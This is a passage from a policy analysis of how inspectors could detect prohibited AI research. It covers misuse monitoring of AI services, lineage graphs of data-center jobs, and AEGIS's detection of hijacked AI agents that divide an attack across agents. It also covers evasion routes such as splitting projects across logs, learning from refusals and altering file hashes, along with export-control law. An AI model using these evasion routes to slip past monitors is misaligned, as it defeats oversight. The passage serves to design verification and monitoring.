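Anthropic also recognized AI research in this traffic. It says that Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to work on designing new models, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. This is some of the best public evidence that reading records of AI sessions can reveal AI development that users were trying to conceal.

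An inspector would have a harder task. Distillation on this scale is unusually easy to notice because it needs huge numbers of similar requests, while a research project may need only a few dozen jobs. Anthropic also does not offer Claude commercially in China, so once it had traced the accounts to Alibaba, it knew that their use broke its rules. An inspector would have to decide whether the research itself was permitted.

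In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further partly because the application seemed to come from civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. In another case, involving a buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses, Anthropic found that each request for a quotation or a supplier seemed "individually mundane".

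These reports show less than the experiments do about how reliable detection is. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, competes with the laboratories it accuses, and cannot count the campaigns it missed. It also does not say how many innocent accounts its methods flagged.

### How an inspector's position differs

An inspector could know much more about who users are than an AI company does, because an agreement could require each account in the log to belong to a named person at a known organization. Sun and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this might help. They considered an idealized defender that understands every request perfectly and an attacker who gets only one try. If every user looked new, the defender had to block about 17.5 percent of honest requests for the same software to stop every attack. If the honest users belonged to stable groups that the defender could recognize,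 that share fell to about 0.8 percent. If the defender also knew who would combine the answers, it had to block none.

A log can show who submitted a job, but it may not show who will later combine the results. Anthropic can ask a user it suspects to verify their identity, which a criminal may have trouble doing. But the inspected party may be a government, which issues identity documents and registers companies, so it could provide genuine papers for any number of apparently separate organizations. Inspectors would need other evidence that two organizations were independent, such as who funds them and where their staff used to work.

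Inspectors would also see more of the activity than Anthropic does. Anthropic notes that it can observe only what people do with Claude, so it may see just one part of an operation that uses several companies' models. It may not see all of that part, because some services that provide access to its models keep no record of the content. A log under an agreement would cover every job in the monitored data centers, including training runs, and the agreement could forbid operators from deleting the records.

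Time is another advantage. An AI company has to decide whether to answer a request while the user is waiting. Brown and colleagues therefore compare each new conversation with a limited number of clusters, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would take too long. Inspectors could wait until the end of the month. Among 100,000 jobs there are about 5 billion pairs. If a list of 1,000 numbers represents each job, comparing all the pairs takes about

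(5 × 10⁹) × 2,000 = 10¹³ operations,

which a single H100 at full speed could finish in about a hundredth of a second. The time saved could go into having a much stronger model read the groups that stand out. Inspectors could also repeat the search when later jobs made an earlier one look different.

Discovering misuse late is less useful when the harm cannot be undone, such as when data has been stolen or a laboratory has learned a training method that works. But a research project usually lasts weeks or months, so a monthly search might still find it before the laboratory has tested the method on a large model.

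Mistakes would also do less harm. When an AI service wrongly blocks a request, the customer loses the answer, but an inspector can let the job run and ask the operator to explain it. Inspectors might therefore tolerate a false-positive rate that would ruin a commercial service, as long as they had time for all the questions. They could also keep their suspicions to themselves at first, whereas a user who is refused learns immediately that the monitor objected. Sun and colleagues found that even their idealized defender loses its advantage when attackers can learn from refusals and try again. However, an agreement between rival states would probably let both sides examine the monitoring software, and a government with a copy could study its weaknesses for as long as it liked.

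Explanations help only if the people giving them know what the work is for. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet program that developed biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the overall goal. Inspectors who interviewed them would have heard sincere but wrong answers. An engineer who runs one part of a divided AI project may be equally uninformed, and so may an AI agent that receives only its own instructions. It would be more useful to interview the people who choose the experiments and read all the results.

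The analogy is weakest on what a monitor should recognize. All the experiments start with a goal that the researchers have defined as harmful, such as breaking into a computer system. Sun and colleagues used only tasks that two commercial models refused when asked directly. A monitor that has put the parts together can therefore compare the result with a clear rule. The assembled parts of a prohibited AI research project, however, look like ordinary research. They may show that a laboratory is trying to train models more efficiently, but AI companies do that every day, and commercial models help them do it.

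A monitor for research would therefore have to group the jobs from each project and then judge whether the project is permitted. Grouping might be easier than for cyberattacks, because experiments in one project often share code, data and staff. If a monitor connected the insurance job with the later runs that tested the weighting rule, a reviewer could see what the company was studying. Under the paper's version of the draft agreement, the reviewer would still have to judge the size of the improvement.

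None of these studies tested whether a monitor could detect prohibited AI research. A fair test would need prohibited projects and, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, lawful projects made up of the same kinds of jobs. For example, a lawful project could be a product team comparing training methods to cut costs. Without lawful projects in the test, a monitor could score well by flagging everyone who does AI research.

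## How could separate jobs be traced to one project?

Monitors on AI services group requests mostly by subject. An inspector with the log of a whole data center has firmer evidence of which jobs belong together, because the jobs in a research project use one another's files. One job cleans some data, another trains a model on it, and a third tests the result. A lineage graph maps these connections. Each job is a node, and two jobs are linked if one used the other's output or both used the same data, code or weights.

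### Five jobs under five labels

Suppose the insurance company really is studying its weighting rule, and its log for the year contains 100,000 jobs. The table below shows five of them. Each letter stands for a file, which the log records by its hash.

| Job | Label | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data cleaning | Archive of past claims | Dataset D |
| 2 | Insurance product | Dataset D, base model B, program P1 | Weights W1 |
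| 3 | Cost reduction | Dataset D, base model B, program P2 | Weights W2 |
| 4 | Safety evaluation | Weights W1 and W2, tests of general reasoning | Results R |
| 5 | Software maintenance (agent session) | Results R, program P1 | Program P3 |

The files connect the five jobs, even though every label is defensible and a reviewer who took the jobs one at a time would find five routine tasks from five teams. Jobs 2 and 3 trained the same base model on the same data, so apart from random variation, only the programs can explain a difference between W1 and W2. The inspector can ask for both programs, check them against their hashes, and see that P1 contains the weighting rule and P2 does not, which makes the two jobs an ablation. Job 4 tested both models on reasoning, not on claims. Job 5 used the results to write a new training program. Together, the jobs show that somebody changed one component,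 measured its effect on general reasoning, and acted on the result.

A product team might do the same before deciding whether to keep the rule. The inspector would learn more from what happens to P3. If P3 trains the next claims model and customers use the weights, the product explanation is well supported. If P3 trains a much larger model on mathematics problems and nobody deploys W1, the company would need to explain why. The inspector would then also know whom to interview, because the log names the accounts behind all five jobs.

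### What the log would have to record

The attested log already contains most of the necessary fields. It would mainly need to add the job that launched each job, the files each job accessed while it ran, and the organization behind each account.

| Field | What it lets an inspector connect |
|---|---|
| Hashes of all files that went in and came out | Jobs that used the same file, or one another's results |
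| The job that launched this one | An agent's session and the experiments it started |
| Files read and written during the job | Jobs whose connection the operator did not declare |
| Account, person and organization | Work by the same people under different labels |
| Start and end times | The order of the jobs, and so the direction of each link |

Many developers keep such records for their own use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common combination of two free tools. DVC identifies the exact bytes of every input, and MLflow records each run's settings, measurements and output files. A standard vocabulary called W3C PROV can connect records from different tools. It has fixed terms for entities (such as files), activities (such as jobs), agents (the people or programs responsible) and the relations between them, such as "used" and "was generated by". An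 agreement could adopt PROV so that inspectors would not have to translate every company's format.

Ordinary records of this kind are easy to edit. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews newer systems that identify datasets, scripts, settings and weights by their hashes and link them in a branching version of the hash chain. Altering dataset D afterward would invalidate the records of W1, W2 and all their descendants.

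Inspectors can also reconstruct some missing links, but only from traces that survive. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes Ursprung, a system that combines operating system records with log files and databases to work out how a machine-learning result was produced. *OpenDataArena* (2025) used AI agents to trace public training datasets back to the older datasets they were built from, and people checked the results.

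Searching a large set of linked records is fast. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a system that seals records of AI agents' runs and links them in a graph. One query finds every run within five links of a faulty input, and 99 percent of these queries finished within 46 milliseconds on a graph with 10 million links and within 168 milliseconds on one with 100 million. An inspector could use the same query to find everything that descends from a suspicious program.

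NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or an outside tool, but it captured only about 65 percent of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios required. Its design links each run to the run that started it, but the sealed records in the released version left out that link. An inspector would need it to connect an agent's session with the experiments it launched.

Hashes match only identical files, so when someone edits a program or trains a model further, the new version can't be linked to the old one unless the log also records the job that made the change. For code that engineers write on their laptops, the log would have to extend beyond the data center.

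### Recording links between AI agents

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that finds some connections without relying on what operators declare. It is designed to protect shared scientific computers against AI agents that an attacker has hijacked. AEGIS monitors the operating system on each machine and records which files an agent opens, which programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts. A central program combines these records into a graph for the whole cluster. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it within a set time, the system raises an alert.

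The researchers compared AEGIS with simpler defenses on four attacks. A monitor that checked each agent separately missed all four, because each agent's activity looked plausible. Three other defenses caught two each, and AEGIS caught all four. When the researchers switched off the comparison between agents, AEGIS missed only one attack, in which one agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out. Its other rules, such as limits on which files an agent may open, were enough to catch the other three. The comparison was essential only when the agents divided the work, but that is the case closest to decomposition.

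AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 lawful actions in six workflows, one of which had two agents collaborating with permission. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each action independently had a 7 percent chance of causing a false alert, 42 actions would still produce none about one time in 20. The central checks used only about 0.04 percent of processor time, although reading files took 28 percent longer in a deliberately extreme test.

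In a research laboratory, agents read one another's output all day, so an alert for each case would be useless. An inspector would store each case as a link and look at the pattern later. A more serious difference is that Li and colleagues assume honest administrators control the machines, while under an agreement the administrators work for the party under inspection. The collecting software would therefore need the same hardware attestation as the rest of the log.

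### Experience from intrusion detection

Computer security has tried the longest to find hidden projects in graphs of this kind. In provenance-based intrusion detection, the nodes are programs, files and network connections, and the links are events between them, such as a program writing a file. Most recent detectors learn what ordinary activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it.

Detectors that do well in published tests have done much worse in practice. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. In one real attack, the attackers had taken over more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. On one of those machines, the best detector, Nodlink, found 86 percent of the malicious processes (running programs) but also flagged 18.5 percent of the innocent ones,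 causing about 39,800 false alarms. None of the other four found more than 40 percent of the attack. On another computer, whose user did new things every day, three of the five flagged more than 23 percent of innocent activity when no attack was under way. Researchers also do new things every day, so a detector that treats novelty as suspicious would probably raise many false alarms in a laboratory too.

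Xiao and colleagues grouped alarms from similar processes and dismissed those that occurred often, which cut Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25 to 10 percent. An analyst who examined one process per group had about a third as much to review. In the mining attack, roughly 67,000 alarms came from 433 distinct items because the same programs ran repeatedly. Inspectors should likewise count suspicious projects rather than individual jobs.

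One correct alarm may be all a security team needs to start an investigation, but it reveals little about the rest of the attack. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) retested several detectors under common rules. On one dataset, 88 percent of the alarms from a detector called Velox were correct, but it found fewer than 1 percent of the processes involved in the attacks. Such a result would be less useful to an inspector than to a security team, because a single small training run, unlike a single process that steals data, is very little evidence of wrongdoing until the inspector has the jobs connected to it.

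Guerra and colleagues also tried a simple rule that flags any program whose name or location did not appear in earlier records. On all four of their main datasets, the rule matched or beat the trained detectors, at their standard alarm thresholds, on a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. With lower thresholds, Velox narrowly beat the rule on one dataset but raised more false alarms. The researchers' own detector beat the rule by a wide margin on the dataset with the most complete records, where 87 percent of the descriptive fields were filled in, compared with 24 to 53 percent elsewhere. The datasets differ in other ways, so completeness may not fully explain this result, but it suggests that negotiators should focus more on getting every log field filled in than on which detector to use.

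Published accuracy figures in this field need careful reading. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined a detector called ThreaTrace, which had a reported precision of 94 percent. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, but only 7 of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms pointed to something the answer key listed as part of the attack. The scoring method also counted an alarm as correct if it pointed to anything within two links of an attack.

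Two links can reach very far in a laboratory's graph. If half of the insurance company's 100,000 jobs use base model B, then jobs 2 and 3 each have a direct link to about 50,000 others, and almost the entire company looks like a single project. One remedy is to give each link a weight that depends on how rare the shared file is:

*w* = log₂(*N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of jobs in the log and *n* is the number that used or produced the file. Base model B gets a weight of 1. Dataset D, which appears in only three jobs, gets a weight of 15. If the inspector keeps only links with a weight above 8, the remaining links come from files shared by fewer than about 390 jobs. The five jobs stay connected, and most of the company's other jobs are no longer linked to them. The right cutoff would vary between companies, and even with a cutoff, a popular internal dataset might link several unrelated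 projects.

### How much does grouping add?

Evidence from one job is usually weak, but weak evidence can add up. Suppose inspectors have sorted a log into 2,000 projects, 5 of which are prohibited. Suppose also that each job they examine has some feature that is 1.5 times as common in prohibited projects as in lawful ones, such as a test of general reasoning on a model meant for a narrow task. If the jobs are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each one:

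odds after *n* jobs = (5 / 1,995) × 1.5ⁿ

| Jobs correctly grouped | Probability that the project is prohibited |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 20 | 89% |

An inspector who saw only five of these jobs would have no reason to act, but one who connected all twenty would have a strong case. Splitting a project among several logs is such a problem because four inspectors with five jobs each would all calculate 2 percent.

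Real jobs are not independent, however. Engineers start a new experiment by copying the last one, so if the first job runs a reasoning test, the next nineteen probably will too. Those nineteen repeat the evidence from the first more than they add to it. A correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If ρ is the average correlation between the evidence from any two jobs in a project, then *n* jobs are worth about

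*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty jobs are worth about four, and the probability falls from 89 percent to just over 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.05, they are worth about ten, which gives 14 percent. Inspectors would therefore learn more from different kinds of evidence about a project, such as its code, its staff and what became of its results, than from the same clue in every job.

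Mistakes in grouping also matter. If five of the twenty jobs belong to a lawful project, and each of those favors "permitted" by 1.5 to 1, they cancel out five of the others and the probability drops to 13 percent. The opposite mistake, grouping jobs because they look suspicious, is more dangerous for honest companies, because anyone who looks for twenty suspicious jobs in a log of 100,000 will find them. The calculation is valid only if the inspector first groups jobs by their links, regardless of how suspicious they look, and then counts all the evidence, including any that points to lawful work.

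### How many flagged projects would be lawful?

Most alarms would be false for projects, as for single jobs, because violations are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of prohibited projects and wrongly flags 2 percent of lawful ones. Among the same 2,000 projects, it would flag on average

0.9 × 5 = 4.5 prohibited projects and 0.02 × 1,995 ≈ 40 lawful ones.

About 4.5 of every 44 flagged projects, or 10 percent, would be prohibited. That rate is far too low to justify an accusation, but it might be high enough for choosing whom to question. If clearing one project took a tenth of the 27 person-weeks that METR spent on Anthropic, 44 projects would take about 120 person-weeks, which a small team could manage. At the rates Nodlink achieved in the mining attack, inspectors would have to investigate about 370 lawful projects to find four prohibited ones.

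A second check on the flagged projects would make a flag much more reliable if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose reviewers read the code and interview the staff, and they too catch 90 percent of prohibited projects and wrongly flag 2 percent of lawful ones. About four prohibited projects and fewer than one lawful project would remain flagged, so about five in six of the remaining projects would be prohibited. But a lawful project that confuses the detector, such as a product team's search for cheaper training methods, may well confuse the reviewers too.

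For half of the flagged projects to be prohibited after a single check, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.2 percent. Many detectors set their alarm threshold at the highest score in a sample of *m* records known to be innocent. If new innocent records resemble the sample, each has a probability of 1/(*m* + 1) of exceeding the threshold. To reach 0.2 percent, inspectors would need roughly 440 projects already confirmed to be lawful. When Moon and colleagues gave one detector only part of a day's innocent records, its typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. A threshold strict enough to reach 0.2 percent would also miss more prohibited projects, and nobody has measured how many.

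### Projects spread over several companies

A project can also be spread across several companies' logs. Suppose one company cleans the data, a second trains the models and a third evaluates them. Each log then contains a few unremarkable jobs, and the links between them appear only when somebody combines the three logs.

The most detailed proposal for combining logs, Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), considers a developer who splits a large training run among several accounts or cloud providers to keep each part below a legal threshold. Each provider flags a job as possible training if it exceeds a limit on total operations, operations per second, or traffic between machines. A separate program then gathers each customer's flagged jobs and adds up the computation of those that ran one after another, and of those that ran at the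 same time while exchanging a lot of data. Inspectors look into the customer if the total reaches the legal threshold or the combined speed is high enough.

Seferis and Fist argue that this would be hard to evade because a disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the computation that training needs. They accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, so there would be few to inspect. They ran no experiments, and their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each verifies its customers' identities, and that all report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They acknowledge that the scheme would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and merge them at the end. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warns that progress in training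 across many sites could make verification much harder.

Adding up the computation used by separate jobs would do little to expose a research project. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for single jobs. That limit is 25,000 times the computation used in all the original transformer experiments, so a project as small as that one would fall far below it even if all its jobs were combined. To connect small experiments, inspectors would have to match files and people across companies, which requires much more detailed records than computation totals.

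Some sites would have no log to contribute. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the draft agreement had left it feasible to train a model on many small unregistered clusters connected over the internet. To close part of this gap, MIRI added a memory limit in April 2026, so any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes on its AI chips, as much as 16 H100s have, must also register. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. Such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, and inspecting one could turn up evidence that leads to the rest. A small research project might need only one site, so there would be no others to trace.

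Banks have the same difficulty with money laundering, since criminals spread their transfers over accounts at many institutions and each bank sees only its own part. *Project Aurora Phase 2*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a 2023 test of pooling that data. The test used artificial data on more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, with laundering patterns planted among the ordinary payments. Pooled analysis detected up to three times more laundering than the banks' separate methods and cut false positives by up to 80 percent. BIS compared pooling with the rule-based systems that banks use now, so some of the gain may come from better software. The planted patterns may also have been easier to find than real ones. Even so, pooling detected more laundering with fewer false positives, whereas adjusting a detection threshold improves one at the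 expense of the other.

Regulators have also pooled real data. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, collected records of cash deposits from the country's four major banks for joint analysis, according to its *Harnessing data for a clearer picture of money laundering*. It used its legal power to demand the data, and the banks sent the files over a secure digital channel. A government could similarly require the AI companies in its territory to hand over records for joint analysis.

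Doing so between rival states would be much harder. A lineage graph contains no code, but it would show a competitor how many experiments a company runs, which models it builds on and which lines of work it has recently expanded. Anthropic kept this kind of information out of METR's public report. An intelligence service could also use the names attached to accounts to decide whom to recruit.

Companies could reduce this exposure with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items that appear on both of their lists and learn nothing else about each other's list. They could compare the hashes of their files this way and disclose only the matches. Most matches would be harmless, because companies everywhere use the same public datasets and open models, so inspectors would first have to remove common files, as they would within one company. The remaining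 matches might come from contractors and suppliers with good reasons to share files. A company could also hide a connection by altering a file so that its hash no longer matched, unless the log also covered the alteration.

Neither government could see all of a project that crosses the border between them without the other's help. If a Chinese company prepared data for an American one, each government would hold only half of the graph. Both have an interest in catching private companies that break the rules, so they might well compare records. But a government that was running the project itself would have good reason to claim that its records were incomplete.

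### Ideas leave no record

A lineage graph cannot track an idea that someone remembers. The weighting rule is only a line or two of code, so an engineer who has seen the results of job 4 can remember it. If she moves to another company and types the rule into a new program, that program has a new hash and no link to the earlier work. If two researchers discuss the rule over lunch, the graph does not record that either. Scher notes that the secrets behind better algorithms are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and this also makes them hard to trace.

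This gap may narrow as AI agents take over more of the work. An agent starting a new session usually has only its weights and what it reads to work from, so any earlier result it builds on is probably in a file or an instruction that the log covers. But a person can still give the agent the idea in a single sentence, and the log would record where that sentence entered the data center but not where it came from.

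A missing history can be a reason to ask questions. Research is difficult, and as Scher points out, researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which tends to leave a paper trail. A laboratory that develops a training method on monitored chips leaves failed runs and discarded versions in the log. If a new method appears in finished form and works on the first large run, somebody may have developed it on unmonitored chips. NovaFabric's design keeps records whose parent is missing and puts a placeholder where the parent should be. Inspectors could search for such gaps, starting with programs that are new and important.

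Many gaps in the log would be innocent, since companies download code, buy it and hire people who already know how to write it. The inspector would have to ask where the program came from. An engineer might truthfully answer that she had thought of it, and the inspector could not use the log to check.

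## How do export controls and other laws treat dual-use work?

Export officials have long had to make decisions about dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, without being able to see what they are for. A corrosion-resistant valve, for example, looks the same whether it is going to a fertilizer factory or to a plant that enriches uranium for bombs. The law has several partial solutions, and an agreement on AI research could borrow some of them.

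### Lists and forbidden uses

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover most dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, administers them. (Lawyers call it BIS, but it has nothing to do with the bank of the same initials.)

Some of the controls are list-based, which means that they describe items by technical features. One entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* gives as an example, covers valves that are at least 5 millimeters in size, have a bellows seal, and consist of or have a lining of aluminum, nickel or certain alloys. An official can check all of this with a ruler and a metal test, without knowing anything about the buyer. For AI chips, the list uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

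TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A data-center chip is on the export control list if it scores 4,800 or more, regardless of its intended use. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800 (990 × 16).

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. It can cover an unlisted item, such as an ordinary pump, if the exporter knows the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. The Bureau can also send an exporter an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on particular sales regardless of what the exporter knew before.

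An agreement could list a known training method, and reviewers would then compare a job's program with the description, regardless of the operator's aims. But most of the draft agreement's research categories depend on what a method would do for AI in general, which nobody can measure in advance the way an exporter can measure a valve.

### "Specially designed" and the paper trail

Many list entries also cover parts "specially designed" for a listed item. The current definition of that term relies mostly on properties and records rather than on the designer's intentions. It took effect in October 2013, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014).

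The definition covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the list entry. The Bureau gives the example of a garage-door opener, which sends a coded signal that could in principle set off an explosive. The opener is not specially designed for detonation because it has a short range and simple coding. A device with a longer range, advanced coding and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed for it.

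The definition also covers any part or software for use with a listed item, and then releases some of them. Screws and springs are always released, as is any part that matches one already in production for an uncontrolled product. A part is also released if its developer can show that it was developed for general use, or for both controlled and uncontrolled products. Even if the design was innocent, the exporter can't claim this last kind of release without documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts.

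The rule on documents would transfer well to research jobs. Suppose the insurance company could use the permitted label only if it had design notes, dated before the run, that explained the weighting rule as a way to decide claims. The attested log could hold a hash of the notes, so the company could not write them after an inspector started asking questions. Missing notes would count against the company, and the inspector would not have to prove a secret purpose. False notes would still be a problem, especially since an AI agent can write a plausible product plan in seconds. Small teams with poor records could also lose the permitted label, even if they had done nothing wrong.

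The garage-door test is less useful here because it compares an item with a function that the list describes, and the weighting rule helps with both insurance claims and general reasoning.

Exporters who can't tell how to classify an item can ask the Bureau for a ruling, or the State Department if the item might count as a weapon. The regulations give the Bureau 14 days to answer a classification request. When departments disagree about a license, the case goes to a committee of officials and can then go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. This effort is worthwhile for a valve, since one ruling can cover thousands of sales of the same design. But a research project changes with every result, so a ruling on one experiment might not cover the next.

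### What an exporter ought to know

End-use controls would be weak if exporters could protect themselves by not asking questions, so the Bureau defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer knowledge from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". The regulations also list warning signs, or red flags, such as a customer who won't say what a product is for or a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. An exporter who notices a red flag has to resolve it before going ahead.

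A similar standard could apply to research that has no physical quantity to measure. It would make liable both the person who collects the results of a divided project and a manager who deliberately avoided learning what the results were for. Cloud providers would have a reason to check how a customer's jobs fit together, since ignoring an obvious pattern could make them liable too.

Good red flags would be harder to write for AI research. A bakery that orders lasers stands out because bakeries don't use them, but an AI company that compares two training methods is doing what AI companies normally do.

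### Chips, cloud access and training

Since 2025, US rules on AI have relied less and less on the purpose of an activity. In May of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that training AI models on advanced chips could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier may need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that a model will have such a use. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* explains that this applies even if nothing in the deal is on the control list.

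Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says a supplier must first find out whether the chips will train models for a customer from one of these countries, which would be a red flag. The supplier must then judge, in light of that red flag, whether it has knowledge of a forbidden use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the Bureau also advised suppliers to look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips.

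A supplier can usually find out where a customer has its headquarters, but predicting what the customer's model will do in two years is much harder, and the customer may not know either.

In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data center abroad could therefore rent customers remote use of chips that nobody could ship to them without a license.

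The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They also need a license for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion.

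Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that work together over a network count as one. The main triggers are who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, although the Bureau calls this an end-use control.

Purpose still matters in one exemption. The Bureau requires no license for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see in online shops and on social media, because it considers them less of a threat. Someone could therefore relabel language model training as recommender work, since the same chips can do both. A technical reviewer could check the label, because a program that trains a recommender usually looks quite different from one that trains a chatbot. The insurance job's code would not show its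 purpose so clearly.

The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center first serves other customers and later supplies a covered company above the threshold, its operator needs a license at that point, even if the operator took no part in the original sale. An agreement could treat research the same way. If an engineer noticed an unexpected gain in reasoning a month after the insurance job, the job would stay lawful, and the duty to seek approval would begin when she decided to investigate. But her decision might leave no record beyond a message to a colleague, whereas a new cloud customer leaves a contract and a bill.

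The threshold is much too high for policing research. At full speed, 760 H100s could reach the draft agreement's limit for legal training runs in about 15 days. They could also run 95 eight-chip experiments at once.

### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

In a letter dated June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used the "is informed" process to control AI models themselves. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports linked the letter to a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it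 disabled the models for everyone.

Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on an end-use control covering military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the action unprecedented in several ways. The military-intelligence control applies only to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none.

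Another problem, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that a model's outputs don't exist until someone uses the model. Until then, a user has only potential access to them, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has said doesn't count as a release of technology. The export control list also lacked a suitable entry. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created one for the weights of certain advanced models, but the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

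On June 26, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, it withdrew the requirement for both groups of models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). By then, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the episode turned the government's voluntary framework for advanced models into de facto licensing.

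The table shows where the main US measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| List entry for model weights (January 2025) | Weights of certain advanced models | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| Policy statement on training (May 2025) | Knowledge of a forbidden military-intelligence or weapons use | Guidance on older end-use controls, including the type Commerce invoked in June 2026 |
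| Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) | Foreign access to Mythos and Fable | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Knowledge that covered companies will get more than 12 million TPP | In force; public comments until January 19, 2027 |

Letters of this kind could be useful in controlling research. An authority can't list next year's training methods in advance, but if it heard of a dangerous one, it could notify the laboratories likely to use it. Those laboratories could not claim ignorance afterward, and inspectors could search the logs for later runs that used the method. But the authority would have to hear of the method first, and every recipient would learn from the letter that the method was worth having. A hasty order can also stop much more than intended, as it did for Anthropic's American customers.

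### The intrusion-software controls

A control that names a technique can restrict people who use it for protection. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, learned this after they added tools for "intrusion software" to their control list in December 2013. Such software gets past a computer's defenses to extract data or to run someone else's instructions. The aim was to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The members listed the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

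Computer security researchers objected that defenders need the same things. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing a program that exploits it, and companies hire specialists to attack their own networks. In May 2015 the Bureau proposed a US version of the control and received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Under the proposal, a researcher might have needed a license to explain a flaw to the foreign company whose product contained it. Later that year Hewlett-Packard found the export rules too difficult to deal with and withdrew its sponsorship of a contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them.

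The United States shelved its proposal and returned to negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and they narrowed the wording on systems. The US rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. They include a license exception for many cybersecurity exports, which is unavailable if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. The definition in force in August 2026 also excludes debuggers and several other common tools by name.

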